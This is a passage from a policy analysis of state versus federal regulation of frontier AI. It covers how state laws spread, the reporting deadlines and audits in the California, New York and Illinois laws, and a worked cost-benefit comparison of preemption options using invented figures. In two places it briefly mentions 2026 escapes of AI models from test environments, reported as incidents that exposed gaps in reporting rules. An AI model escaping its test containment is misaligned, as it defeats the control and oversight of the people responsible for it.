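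But state experiments produce useful evidence for Congress only if the results come in before it chooses a national rule. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. If Congress imposed a ceiling in 2027, it would have to judge the state laws mostly by their text, because they would have barely been tested.

### What predicts which state laws spread

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) provides the fullest recent evidence on how state laws spread. It follows 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, with 549 drawn from a database compiled by political scientists and 53 from economics papers on the effects of state laws.

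For each year, they looked at the states that had not yet adopted a policy and checked whether similar states already had. They measured similarity in several ways and scored each on the same scale, where zero means that similar states had adopted the policy about as often as chance would suggest and one means that they had done so far more often. The table gives the results for the 2010s. Its last column shows what they mean for a state that would otherwise have a 5% chance of adopting the policy that year, which is close to the recent average.

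| States similar in | Estimated effect | Chance of adoption at a score of one |
|---|---|---|
| Party in full control of state government | 0.64 | 9.1% |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| Location | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| Population, income and industry | 0.20 | 6.0% |

Location mattered about as much in the 1970s, with an effect of 0.36, but the vote share had an effect of only 0.10. Party control had no consistent effect until the 2000s. Learning between neighbors could explain the older pattern, although nearby states also have similar problems and compete with each other. The newer pattern is harder to explain as learning, unless officials now learn mostly from their own party.

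The recent expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows that partisanship can outweigh need. The federal government at first paid the full cost of covering newly eligible patients, and later 90%. Republican-leaning states were still slower to join, or stayed out, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. In the 1960s, by contrast, states' politics did not predict how quickly they first adopted Medicaid.

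DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a hypothetical policy that California introduced in 2000 would spread. The policy spread through the West and to states such as Florida when they used the patterns of the 1990s. When they used those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and was less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

These results mostly describe patterns and don't establish causes. The economists could not tell whether most of the policies worked, but they could sort the smaller group from economics papers into effective and ineffective policies. Party politics had become more important to the spread of both kinds. That casts doubt on the fourth step, in which better rules are supposed to spread because they are better.

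All three states with frontier laws had Democratic governors and legislatures when they enacted them, which fits the recent pattern. But legislators in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska have also introduced frontier bills. Support for these laws may not yet divide as neatly by party as support for Medicaid expansion did, though three laws are too few to tell.

### What differing frontier laws can reveal

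A researcher studying the minimum wage can compare workers in a state that raised it with workers across the border. Researchers studying state rules for frontier models cannot make this kind of comparison. If California's law makes a developer add a safeguard, people in Ohio get the same safeguard, so researchers cannot use Ohio to see what would have happened without it.

Catastrophes are also too rare for counting them to reveal much about the effect of state laws. If the chance of one each year were 1% without the laws and 0.5% with them, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the laws and 95% with them. Ten years without one would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the laws had worked.

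Separate models for each state would not solve the problem. If 25 states had the laws and 25 did not, and each state faced an independent risk at those rates, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years would be 1.25 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, or reverse it.

Officials can learn more from what happens before a catastrophe, such as how companies write frameworks and report incidents. The table lists the most useful comparisons among the three laws.

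| Difference between the laws | What officials could compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports due in 72 hours or 15 days | Early and later reports on the same incident | A developer may send one report to every state |
| Frameworks that describe an approach, or explain it in detail | One company's framework before and after New York's law takes effect | Models and other laws will change too |
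| A yearly outside audit, in Illinois only | Auditors' findings, their fees and what companies then correct | The audit covers the whole company, so no other state offers a comparison |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation, in New York only | How quickly each state closes a gap in its law | Few gaps may appear in any year |

The reporting deadlines allow an unusually clean comparison because, from January 2027, a single incident could produce a report to New York within 72 hours and a fuller one to California up to 12 days later. Checking how often the early reports were wrong about the cause would help show whether the shorter deadline is useful or the longer one is a needless delay. But a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to send every state the same report within 72 hours. If the developer did so, its reports could not be used for this comparison.

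To judge audits, legislators first need to know whether enough qualified auditors exist, what they charge, how often they find that a company broke its own framework, and whether the company then fixes the problem. Illinois can answer these questions without a comparison group, but it cannot easily show that an audited company is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

An analyst could compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, since those below it don't need an audit. But there may be only one or two companies on each side, and a company with $450 million in revenue may differ from one with $50 billion in many other ways.

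The second step is even harder because the public will see only summaries of the incident reports. Officials could learn more, and sooner, by comparing reports with their counterparts in other states, if their laws let them share the details. Without some sharing, each of the three offices could have only part of the evidence needed for a useful study.

### How the text of SB 53 spread

The text of California's SB 53 spread to other bills before the law could produce results. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Less than three months later, New York enacted the final version of its own law, which closely matches SB 53, and Illinois followed in July. In June, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft took some of their transparency provisions from SB 53 "almost verbatim", according to Bullock. California had not published any incident summaries, so these legislators could not have known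 from public figures whether its reporting system worked.

States have copied laws with even less care. In a well-known case that Strumpf retells, ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes three reasons that policies spread: competition, learning and imitation. Imitation can follow party lines, as when Democratic states copy each other's gun laws or Republican states copy each other's abortion bans. All three can produce identical statutes, so matching text doesn't show why a law spread.

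Copying can still be sensible. New York's legislators knew that California's text had passed, that its governor had signed it and that large developers could accept it. This was useful political information, though it wasn't evidence about safety. Using the same words also spared companies much of the patchwork cost. But comparing the two laws teaches us less the more closely they match. An opponent of preemption therefore can't fairly cite the matching provisions as proof that the patchwork is cheap and also claim a large benefit from experiments on those provisions.

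The parts that differ are more promising: the 72-hour deadline, the ownership filings, New York's rulemaking power and the Illinois audit. Another government could test, keep or reject each of them.

Congress has already borrowed from this list. The June draft had California's 15-day deadline and, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, left out the ownership filings. The same sponsors then included the shorter deadline, the filings and a yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, so they had evidently looked beyond California for ideas. But no company had yet reported an incident under either state's 72-hour deadline, so the sponsors can't have based the change on how well that deadline worked.

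Legislators learned more from real incidents than from differences between the states. The 2026 escapes from test environments exposed the gap in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, and both the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and California's governor proposed wider reporting. One law in force was enough to reveal that gap, but a second state with a broader definition would have shown whether officials could cope with the extra reports.

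So far, state legislators have shown Congress that rules for frontier AI can pass, but not how well those rules work. At least one state is trying to correct its own law after seeing that it missed something. The Illinois audit requirement will be the first large difference between states to produce results that other governments can study.

### California's furniture standard

California once corrected a flawed safety rule, and the corrected version later became the national standard. From 1975, the state required the foam in upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame. Manufacturers usually met this requirement by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Many sold the same sofas nationwide, so people in other states got the chemicals too.

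Researchers later linked some of these chemicals to health problems and found them in people's blood and household dust. Others questioned whether the treated foam gave much protection, because a furniture fire usually starts in the fabric that covers the foam. In 2012 Governor Jerry Brown told state officials to revise the standard. The new version, Technical Bulletin 117-2013, tests whether furniture resists smoldering from sources such as a dropped cigarette, and manufacturers can meet it without flame retardants.

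The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed its own furniture standard in 2008 but never finished it. In December 2020 Congress made California's revised test the national standard, effective June 2021, and displaced other state rules on furniture fire safety.

This history supports state experimentation, but not quite in the way Brandeis described. California's first standard lasted nearly forty years and created a risk for the rest of the country. The evidence against it came mostly from laboratories and health research, because furniture made to California's test was also sold in other states. The experiment was valuable because California could change its rule once the evidence was in.

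If Congress had made the 1975 test a national ceiling in 1990, California could not have dropped it in 2013, and the correction would have depended on a federal commission that had spent years on the subject without finishing a rule. A federal agency in charge from the start might have chosen a better test. But when the first rules on a subject are likely to contain mistakes, the analyst should ask which government could fix them soonest.

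That question matters more for frontier AI than for sofas, because the technology changes faster. SB 53's gap in incident reporting became obvious in its first year, and a freeze would stop California from closing it. The FRONTIER Act's definition would close that gap, but the country would have to wait for Congress, or for a federal agency with enough power to act, to close the next one.

Bullock makes a similar point about the June draft. He considers the three state laws a foundation for later ones and expects states to pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so he fears that broad preemption could lock in a framework that is good for 2026 but inadequate a few years later.

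### A formula for what a freeze forgoes

An analyst can turn this concern into a cost with a simple formula:

F = N × V × Y

- N is the number of useful innovations per year that states would have produced without the freeze.
- V is the yearly value of each one, after subtracting the cost of complying with it.
- Y is the average number of years that the country goes without each one.

F is then the loss from each year of the freeze.

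Suppose states would try two new provisions a year, one in ten would turn out to be useful, and each useful one would be worth $20 million a year. N is then 0.2 useful provisions a year. A three-year freeze would delay a useful provision due on the first day by three years and one due on the last day by almost nothing, for an average delay of 1.5 years. The loss is 0.2 × $20 million × 1.5, or $6 million, for each year of the freeze, and $18 million in total before discounting.

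A ten-year freeze is a little over three times as long as the three-year freeze, but it raises the average wait to five years, so the total loss is about eleven times as large, at $200 million. These figures assume that states catch up as soon as the freeze ends. If they need two more years to pass the laws they had put off, the loss from the three-year freeze rises from $18 million to $42 million.

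For a permanent ceiling, Y depends on how long the federal government takes to make the same improvement. California revised its furniture test about seven years before a federal law adopted the revision. With the same delay, the loss in this example would be $28 million for each year's missed innovations. If a federal agency could update its rules within a year, the loss would fall to $4 million.

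A freeze also prevents harmful state rules, so the analyst should use the same method to estimate their cost and subtract it. If there were a 10% chance each year of a new state rule with a net cost of $30 million a year, and such a rule usually lasted four years, a freeze would avoid an expected $12 million of harm for each year it lasted. That is twice the $6 million lost in the three-year example, so on these figures the freeze would be worth having. This correction is important because a bad state rule on frontier AI can raise costs for customers across the country, who have to rely on that state's legislature to repeal it.

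N is the hardest number to estimate. The laws enacted in New York and Illinois differ from California's in at least four substantial ways, which gives some idea of how often states try something new, but not of how often the new provisions are useful. The analyst could break N into four parts: how many new provisions states would try, the chance that each is an improvement, the chance that anyone could tell it was an improvement, and the chance that a legislature would then act on it.

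The analyst should also avoid counting the same benefit twice. The Illinois audit's direct protection is already part of what the country loses if Congress displaces the law. Of the audit's benefits, V should therefore include only the further gains from its lessons, such as a cheaper or better federal audit. V should also include the value of improvements that states have not yet enacted, unless the analyst has already forecast them in the baseline and counted their value elsewhere.

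For most state policies, much of the gain from experiments comes when a successful policy spreads. If Oregon finds a better way to train unemployed workers, people in Ohio gain nothing until Ohio copies it. With frontier AI, a better safeguard required by Illinois may already protect people in Ohio, so Ohio gains much less by copying the law. Copying it mainly gives Ohio its own power to enforce the rule and keeps some protection in place if Illinois repeals its version. Experiments with frontier AI rules are therefore valuable mostly for finding a better rule or correcting a bad one, and only one large state has to act on what is learned.

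The formula also suits break-even analysis, which OMB (2003) calls threshold analysis. If a freeze saves companies $1 million a year in patchwork costs, and N and Y are 0.2 and 1.5, the freeze costs more than it saves once a useful innovation is worth more than about $3.3 million a year. An official who finds that figure implausible can see which assumption to dispute.

The options differ in how much of this learning would be lost. A freeze on new duties leaves existing differences in place, so officials could still compare reporting deadlines and, if the freeze allows it, study the Illinois audit. A ceiling ends those comparisons too, and prevents states from correcting their own rules on the subjects it covers. A floor lets states try rules stricter than the federal minimum, but they can't test whether weaker ones would be enough. If states accept federal filings for matching duties, companies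 avoid most of the duplicate paperwork and states can still experiment with the other duties.

### Federal pilots, sunset dates and periodic review

Congress could try to replace the learning lost by preempting state rules. Cai and Treisman (2007) point out in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that a central government can vary policy by region, although Strumpf assumed it must use one policy everywhere. For frontier AI, varying policy by company would make more sense. A federal agency could give half the developers a 72-hour reporting deadline and the other half 15 days, then compare their reports after a year.

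Such a pilot would have an advantage over state experiments, because the agency could assign developers to deadlines at random and see every report. Its weakness is the small number of developers. With eight companies, four on each deadline, there are 70 ways to divide them. Even if the deadline made no difference, the four with more time would write the four best reports by chance one time in 70. A result that clear would be persuasive, but anything much weaker could be luck. The agency could learn more from the same companies by switching each one to the other deadline halfway through.

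Pilots also face political resistance. Strumpf notes that voters and their representatives may resist getting the less promising version of a policy. A developer would surely object if it had to pay for an audit and its closest competitor did not. Congress would have to clearly authorize treating developers differently. The 2023 text that encouraged agencies to learn by trying different rules is no longer in force.

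The June draft would set up federal testbeds for AI systems and a voluntary program for testing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the testbeds would cover areas such as security weaknesses and the use of computing power. They could show that a model is dangerous, but not whether audits or reporting deadlines make companies behave better.

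A sunset date ends preemption automatically unless Congress renews it. In the formula, a sunset limits Y. The June draft included a three-year sunset, but the FRONTIER Act dropped it. A sunset works best if Congress has some evidence when it decides whether to renew. A ban that stops every state experiment for three years would leave Congress with results from only the federal rule. Congress could avoid this by letting one or two states continue with a stricter rule, or by requiring the federal agency to run a pilot before the sunset date.

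Periodic review could lead to faster corrections without returning power to the states. The June draft would require the director of the federal testing body to recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028, much as California's Department of Technology must. But the director could only recommend changes, and the duty extends only to definitions. Such a review might have caught the gap in incident reporting, though it would not cover whether a yearly audit was worth its fee.

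A stronger review would cover each main duty, use published data on incidents and audits, and require the agency to propose a change or explain why none was needed. Congress would also have to give the agency power to make the change. If the agency can only report to Congress, the years lost in the formula keep adding up until Congress passes another law.

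## A worked comparison with numbers

This example applies the same arithmetic to all six options. The inputs below are invented round numbers, not estimates of what the real laws cost or prevent. Only one has a rough real counterpart. The $250,000 for each additional state's law falls within the range of $33,500 to $815,500 derived from the 2024 federal reporting proposal.

| Invented input | Value |
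|---|---|
| Large frontier developers | 8 |
| Duties that all three states share | $4 million a year for each developer |
| Outside audit, which one state requires | $1.5 million a year for each developer |
| Each state law after the first | $250,000 a year for each developer |
| Sending a federal filing to a state that accepts it | $50,000 a year for each developer and state |
| Running the federal program | $10 million a year |
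| Expected loss from catastrophes, with the state laws in force | $100 million a year |
| Further harm the state laws prevent | $60 million a year: $50 million through the shared duties and $10 million through the audit |
| Useful new state provisions | 0.3 a year |

### What each option costs developers

In the baseline, three states have laws and the federal government has none. Each developer pays $4 million for the shared duties, $1.5 million for the audit and a combined $500,000 for the second and third states, or $6 million in all. Eight developers pay a total of $48 million.

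One federal law with exactly the same duties would cost each developer $5.5 million and all eight $44 million. The patchwork cost is therefore $4 million, a twelfth of the total.

A federal floor leaves the three state laws in place and adds a fourth government to file with, so the total cost rises from $48 million to $50 million. If the states accept the federal filing in place of their own, each developer pays $5.5 million plus three payments of $50,000, and the total is $45.2 million. A moratorium with no federal duties eliminates all $48 million, but $44 million of that is a stringency saving.

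| Option | Developers pay per year | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | $48 million | None |
| Federal floor | $50 million | $2 million more |
| Freeze on new state duties | $50 million at first | $2 million more at first |
| Federal filing that states accept | $45.2 million | $2.8 million less |
| Federal ceiling | $44 million | $4 million less |
| Moratorium with no federal duties | Nothing | $48 million less |

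These totals assume that every duty is already in force, which won't be true of the real laws until 2028. In a year before the audit begins, the baseline would be $36 million. A federal law that required an audit immediately would then cost developers $8 million more than the state laws, even though it ended the patchwork.

The audit costs $12 million a year and prevents $10 million in expected harm. On these figures, a federal ceiling without the audit would save $16 million and give up $10 million in protection, for a net gain of $6 million, compared with $4 million for a ceiling that includes the audit. The extra $2 million comes from dropping the audit, which costs more than the harm it prevents. An analyst who tests each duty separately will notice this, while one who compares whole packages may attribute the extra $2 million to uniformity.

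### How much extra risk would cancel the savings

Nobody can measure how the choice between federal and state rules would change the chance of a catastrophe. We can still calculate how large an increase in that chance would cancel an option's yearly saving, by dividing the saving by the loss from a catastrophe. This is called break-even analysis. A ceiling saves $4 million a year, so for a $100 billion catastrophe the break-even increase is 4 in 100,000. If the ceiling raised the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by more than that, the added expected loss would exceed the saving.

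| Option | Yearly saving | Added yearly chance that cancels it, for a $100 billion loss | The same, for a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal filing that states accept | $2.8 million | 2.8 in 100,000 | 280 in 100,000 |
| Federal ceiling | $4 million | 4 in 100,000 | 400 in 100,000 |
| Moratorium with no federal duties | $48 million | 48 in 100,000 | 4,800 in 100,000 |

An added chance of 4 in 100,000 means one extra catastrophe every 25,000 years, on average. No study could detect a change that small, so supporters and opponents of the ceiling would have to argue about whether federal officials would enforce the same duties about as well as three states do. The ceiling could also lower the chance of catastrophe. If federal testers with access to classified information reduced it by 4 in 100,000, the ceiling would be worth twice its cost saving.

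For a $1 billion loss, the same saving covers a rise of 0.4 percentage points, or one extra catastrophe every 250 years. The moratorium's saving covers 4.8 points, or one every 21 years. Two people who agree on every cost can still disagree about preemption if one assumes a $1 billion accident and the other a $100 billion one, because their break-even points differ by a factor of 100.

The smaller loss is close to the legal threshold for a catastrophe, which about 50 deaths would also meet. If an agency valued each life at $12 million, also an invented figure, 50 deaths would come to $600 million, and a rise of about 0.67 points would cancel the ceiling's saving. A loss at the threshold poorly represents the larger losses above it, so an analysis that reports only this result will make preemption look safer than it may be.

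One way to combine the two is to add their expected losses. A 5% yearly chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.05% yearly chance of losing $100 billion each contribute $50 million, which gives the $100 million in the table of inputs. The ceiling then breaks even if it raises the expected loss by 4%, and the moratorium breaks even at 48%.

The state laws prevent $60 million of harm a year, so a ceiling that saves $4 million breaks even if the federal law prevents $56 million of harm, or 93% as much. The moratorium saves $48 million but prevents no harm, which leaves the country $12 million a year worse off than under the state laws. It would have a net benefit only if the state laws prevented less than $48 million of harm a year.

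### Adding what states might learn

The break-even results so far assume that state laws don't change. Suppose instead that the ceiling lasts three years, the term Roll Call reported for preemption in the June draft, and that states would otherwise produce 0.3 useful new provisions a year. The ceiling saves $4 million in patchwork cost each year, or $12 million in all.

For simplicity, new provisions are assumed to take effect at the start of each year and stay in force. The country goes without 0.3 of a provision in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The total is 1.8 innovation-years, where one innovation-year means going without one useful provision for one year.

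| Year | Useful provisions missing | Patchwork cost saved | Expected harm, if each provision would cut the expected loss by 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | $4 million | $2 million |
| 2 | 0.6 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 3 | 0.9 | $4 million | $6 million |
| Total | 1.8 innovation-years | $12 million | $12 million |

Dividing $12 million by 1.8 gives about $6.7 million a year for each provision, or 6.7% of the $100 million expected loss. If a typical useful provision would cut the expected loss by more than that, the three-year ceiling costs more in forgone learning than it saves in paperwork. Complying with each provision also costs money. At $250,000 per developer, or $2 million a year in total, this raises the threshold to 8.7%.

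Whether 6.7% is plausible depends on the kind of provision. A rule might reach it by getting reports of escaped models that no state law covered before, but probably wouldn't by shortening a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

The break-even point depends somewhat on the timing assumption and more on the length of the ceiling. If new provisions arrive evenly through the year, the total is 1.35 innovation-years and the break-even point rises to 8.9%. If states need two years after the ceiling ends to pass what they had put off, the total doubles from 1.8 to 3.6 innovation-years and the break-even point falls to 3.3%. Under a ten-year ceiling, if federal rules do not catch up, the country loses 16.5 innovation-years and saves $40 million, so a provision would need to cut the expected loss by only 2.4% to break even.

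A freeze on new state duties saves none of the existing $4 million, because the three laws stay. Compared with a floor, it avoids the cost of further state laws. If one more state would have copied the existing laws each year, the freeze saves $2 million in the first year, $4 million in the second and $6 million in the third, which happens to total $12 million again.

Both options have the benefit of blocking bad state rules. If states would also adopt 0.1 harmful rules a year, each with a net cost of $20 million a year, three years of preemption would avoid 0.6 rule-years of them. That is worth another $12 million, as much as the whole patchwork saving, and advocates of state experiments who count only the good ones leave it out. Including it doubles the break-even point for useful provisions to 13.3%.

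### The cost of running the federal program

Federal rules need staff to carry them out. The FRONTIER Act assigns rulemaking and licensing to a new office, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also lists a public registry of developers and a yearly study of the verification market by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. If this work costs $10 million a year, it turns the ceiling's $4 million saving into a net cost of $6 million.

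To be worth having, the ceiling then has to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss by 6 in 100,000, which is the same as cutting the $100 million expected loss by 6%. The floor has to cut that expected loss by 12%, and accepted filings have to cut it by 7.2%. With identical duties, all of that reduction has to come from better enforcement, expertise that states lack, or coverage of developers that the state laws miss.

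With the $10 million added, "no federal rule" has a lower measured cost than every option except the moratorium. The order of the federal options doesn't change, because all of them need the office. The ceiling still costs $1.2 million a year less than accepted filings. That difference may matter more to Congress than the $4 million the ceiling's supporters would quote, because a legislator who has decided to pass a federal law is no longer choosing between a ceiling and the present patchwork.

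Over three years, the difference comes to $3.6 million. Spread over 1.8 innovation-years, that is $2 million a year for each provision. So if useful state provisions typically cut the expected loss by more than 2%, accepted filings do better than the ceiling. Two things could raise that bar considerably:

- If the ceiling let three states close offices that cost $1 million a year each, its lead would grow to $4.2 million a year and the bar to 7%.
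- If states would otherwise adopt harmful rules at the rate above, and the offices stayed open, the bar would be 8.7%.

### Changing the baseline and the number of states

Each additional state that copies the existing laws adds $2 million a year to the patchwork cost. At six laws, the patchwork costs $10 million a year, and a ceiling saves enough to cover the cost of administering it. Accepted filings save enough to cover their administrative cost at eight laws. The next table repeats the calculation for the three baselines, with nine laws in the second, and includes the $10 million administrative cost wherever there is a federal program.

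| Option | Three laws persist | Nine states have laws | State laws fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | $12 million more | $12 million more | $54 million more |
| Freeze on new state duties | $12 million more | No change | $54 million more |
| Federal filing that states accept | $7.2 million more | $2.4 million less | $54 million more |
| Federal ceiling | $6 million more | $6 million less | $54 million more |
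| Moratorium with no federal duties | $48 million less | $60 million less | No change |

With nine state laws, the ceiling and accepted filings both become cheaper than doing nothing. This is the best case for the patchwork argument, but it depends on a forecast that six more copied laws will pass.

If a second state required its own audit and refused to accept the first one, that single law would cost developers another $12 million a year, as much as six copied laws would add. An analyst should therefore spend more effort forecasting duplicate audits and tests than counting states.

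If the state laws are no longer in force, every federal option costs the same $54 million, so cost stops being a reason to prefer a ceiling to a floor. The floor has the advantage of letting states legislate again. A federal rule also adds the most protection under this baseline. If the federal duties prevent the same $60 million in harm that the state laws did, the rule produces a net benefit of $6 million a year.

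Averaging the baselines hides this. If their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table, the ceiling's expected cost is $12 million a year. The expected harm it prevents is also $12 million, all of it from the 20% chance that the state laws fall. The average alone would suggest that the rule breaks even, while the separate results show that it works mainly as insurance against the loss of state law.

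### Work that developers would do without a law

Suppose developers would carry on with all the shared duties even if no law required them. The moratorium would then save $16 million a year ($12 million for the audit and $4 million for the patchwork) instead of $48 million. It would give up only the $10 million in protection that the audit provides. Its net effect would change from a loss of $12 million to a gain of $6 million, so it would rank above "no federal rule".

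The moratorium breaks even if developers would voluntarily continue about two-thirds of the shared work. If they would continue only half, it saves $32 million and gives up $35 million in benefits, a net loss of $3 million. The forecast of voluntary work is therefore one of the most important in the analysis. An analyst who assumes full voluntary compliance should have to show why a company would keep paying for the work once no state could require it.

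Voluntary work barely affects the comparison between the ceiling and the state laws. Developers perform the shared duties under both, so the $4 million difference stays the same.

### A year with no enforceable duties

If Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is a ceiling, it leaves a gap before the federal framework and audit duties begin. In the example, if developers stop all compliance work during a one-year gap, they save $48 million and the country loses $60 million in protection, so the ceiling starts with a net cost of $12 million.

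Excluding administration, the ceiling then recovers $4 million a year and takes three more years to break even. Accepted filings have no such gap, because the state laws stay in force until the federal filing is ready, and they save $2.8 million a year from then on. The ceiling saves only $1.2 million a year more than that, so it takes ten years after the gap to catch up. Keeping state duties in force until the federal ones began would restore the ceiling's lead at once.

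The $48 million that developers save during the gap is also a one-time saving. Under OIRA's method for the regulatory budget, it is worth only about $3.4 million a year, a third of what the federal program costs to run.

### Where discounting changes the answer

The 7% rate, one of two discount rates in Circular A-4, comes from Circular A-94, a separate OMB document. In April 2025, OMB's director revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94 and restored the 1992 text (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*), so the two circulars are consistent again.

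The discount rate hardly affects the break-even point for the three-year ceiling, because the savings and losses fall in nearly the same years. With all effects counted at the end of each year, the patchwork saving is worth $10.5 million at a 7% discount rate and $11.3 million at 3%. The 1.8 innovation-years shrink to 1.54 and 1.68, respectively. The break-even point is 6.7% without discounting, 6.8% at the 7% rate, and 6.7% at the 3% rate.

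Discounting matters more when the savings come first and the danger later. Suppose the ceiling saves $4 million a year for ten years, and its only drawback is that it raises the chance of a $100 billion loss in the tenth year alone. Without discounting, an increase of 40 in 100,000 cancels the savings. At a 3% discount rate the increase has to be 46 in 100,000, and at 7% it has to be 55. Anyone who expects models to become much more dangerous over the decade should ask for this version, because a calculation that uses the same risk every year leaves out that change.

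### Effects without a dollar value

The tables omit some effects. Illinois residents may value having their own officials who can act, apart from any harm those officials prevent. A second enforcer may notice a violation that the first ignored for political reasons. Developers, on the other hand, may value knowing that one set of rules will last.

In the 2003 text, OMB advises that when unmeasured effects are important, the option with the largest measured net benefit may not be the best one. It says the agency should use professional judgment, run a break-even analysis, and explain which unmeasured effects matter most and why. The measured difference between a ceiling and accepted filings is $1.2 million a year, or about a third of a cent for each American. An official could reasonably let unmeasured effects outweigh a difference of that size, as long as he or she names them in the analysis,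 but would need much better grounds to set aside the moratorium's $12 million net loss, and better still to ignore the $60 million in protection underlying that figure.

### Checks for a reader of such an analysis

A published analysis of AI preemption will be much longer than this example and use different numbers, but readers can easily look for the mistakes that would change its result.

1. Find the state laws in the baseline. If they are missing, a federal law that duplicates them appears to cost developers $44 million instead of saving them $4 million, and a moratorium appears to have no effects at all.
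2. Look for the cost of one equally strict national law. An analysis that never subtracts it may present $48 million as patchwork cost when the true figure is $4 million, a twelvefold exaggeration.
3. Ask what happened to the protection. The moratorium's $48 million saving is real, but it comes with $60 million in lost protection, and an analysis that reports only the first figure has done half the sum.
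4. Where the analyst credits state experiments, ask who will see the results and who could act on them. The 0.3 provisions a year are useful only if somebody can tell that they work. If officials could recognise just half of them, the total would fall to 0.9 innovation-years and the break-even point would rise from 6.7% to 13.3%. If incident reports and audits stay secret from other governments, little of the credit may survive.
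5. Check that harmful state rules appear beside useful ones. In the example, leaving them out hides a $12 million benefit of preemption.
6. Look for the federal office. Its $10 million turns the ceiling's saving into a $6 million cost.
7. See whether the ceiling's only rival is the present patchwork. Against accepted filings, its advantage falls from $4 million to $1.2 million.
8. Compare the date on which state duties end with the date on which federal duties begin. A gap of one year costs a net $12 million, three times the ceiling's yearly saving.
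9. Ask how large a catastrophe the analyst assumed. The ceiling's break-even point is 4 in 100,000 for a $100 billion loss and 400 in 100,000 for a $1 billion loss, so an analysis that gives only one of them has already made much of the decision.
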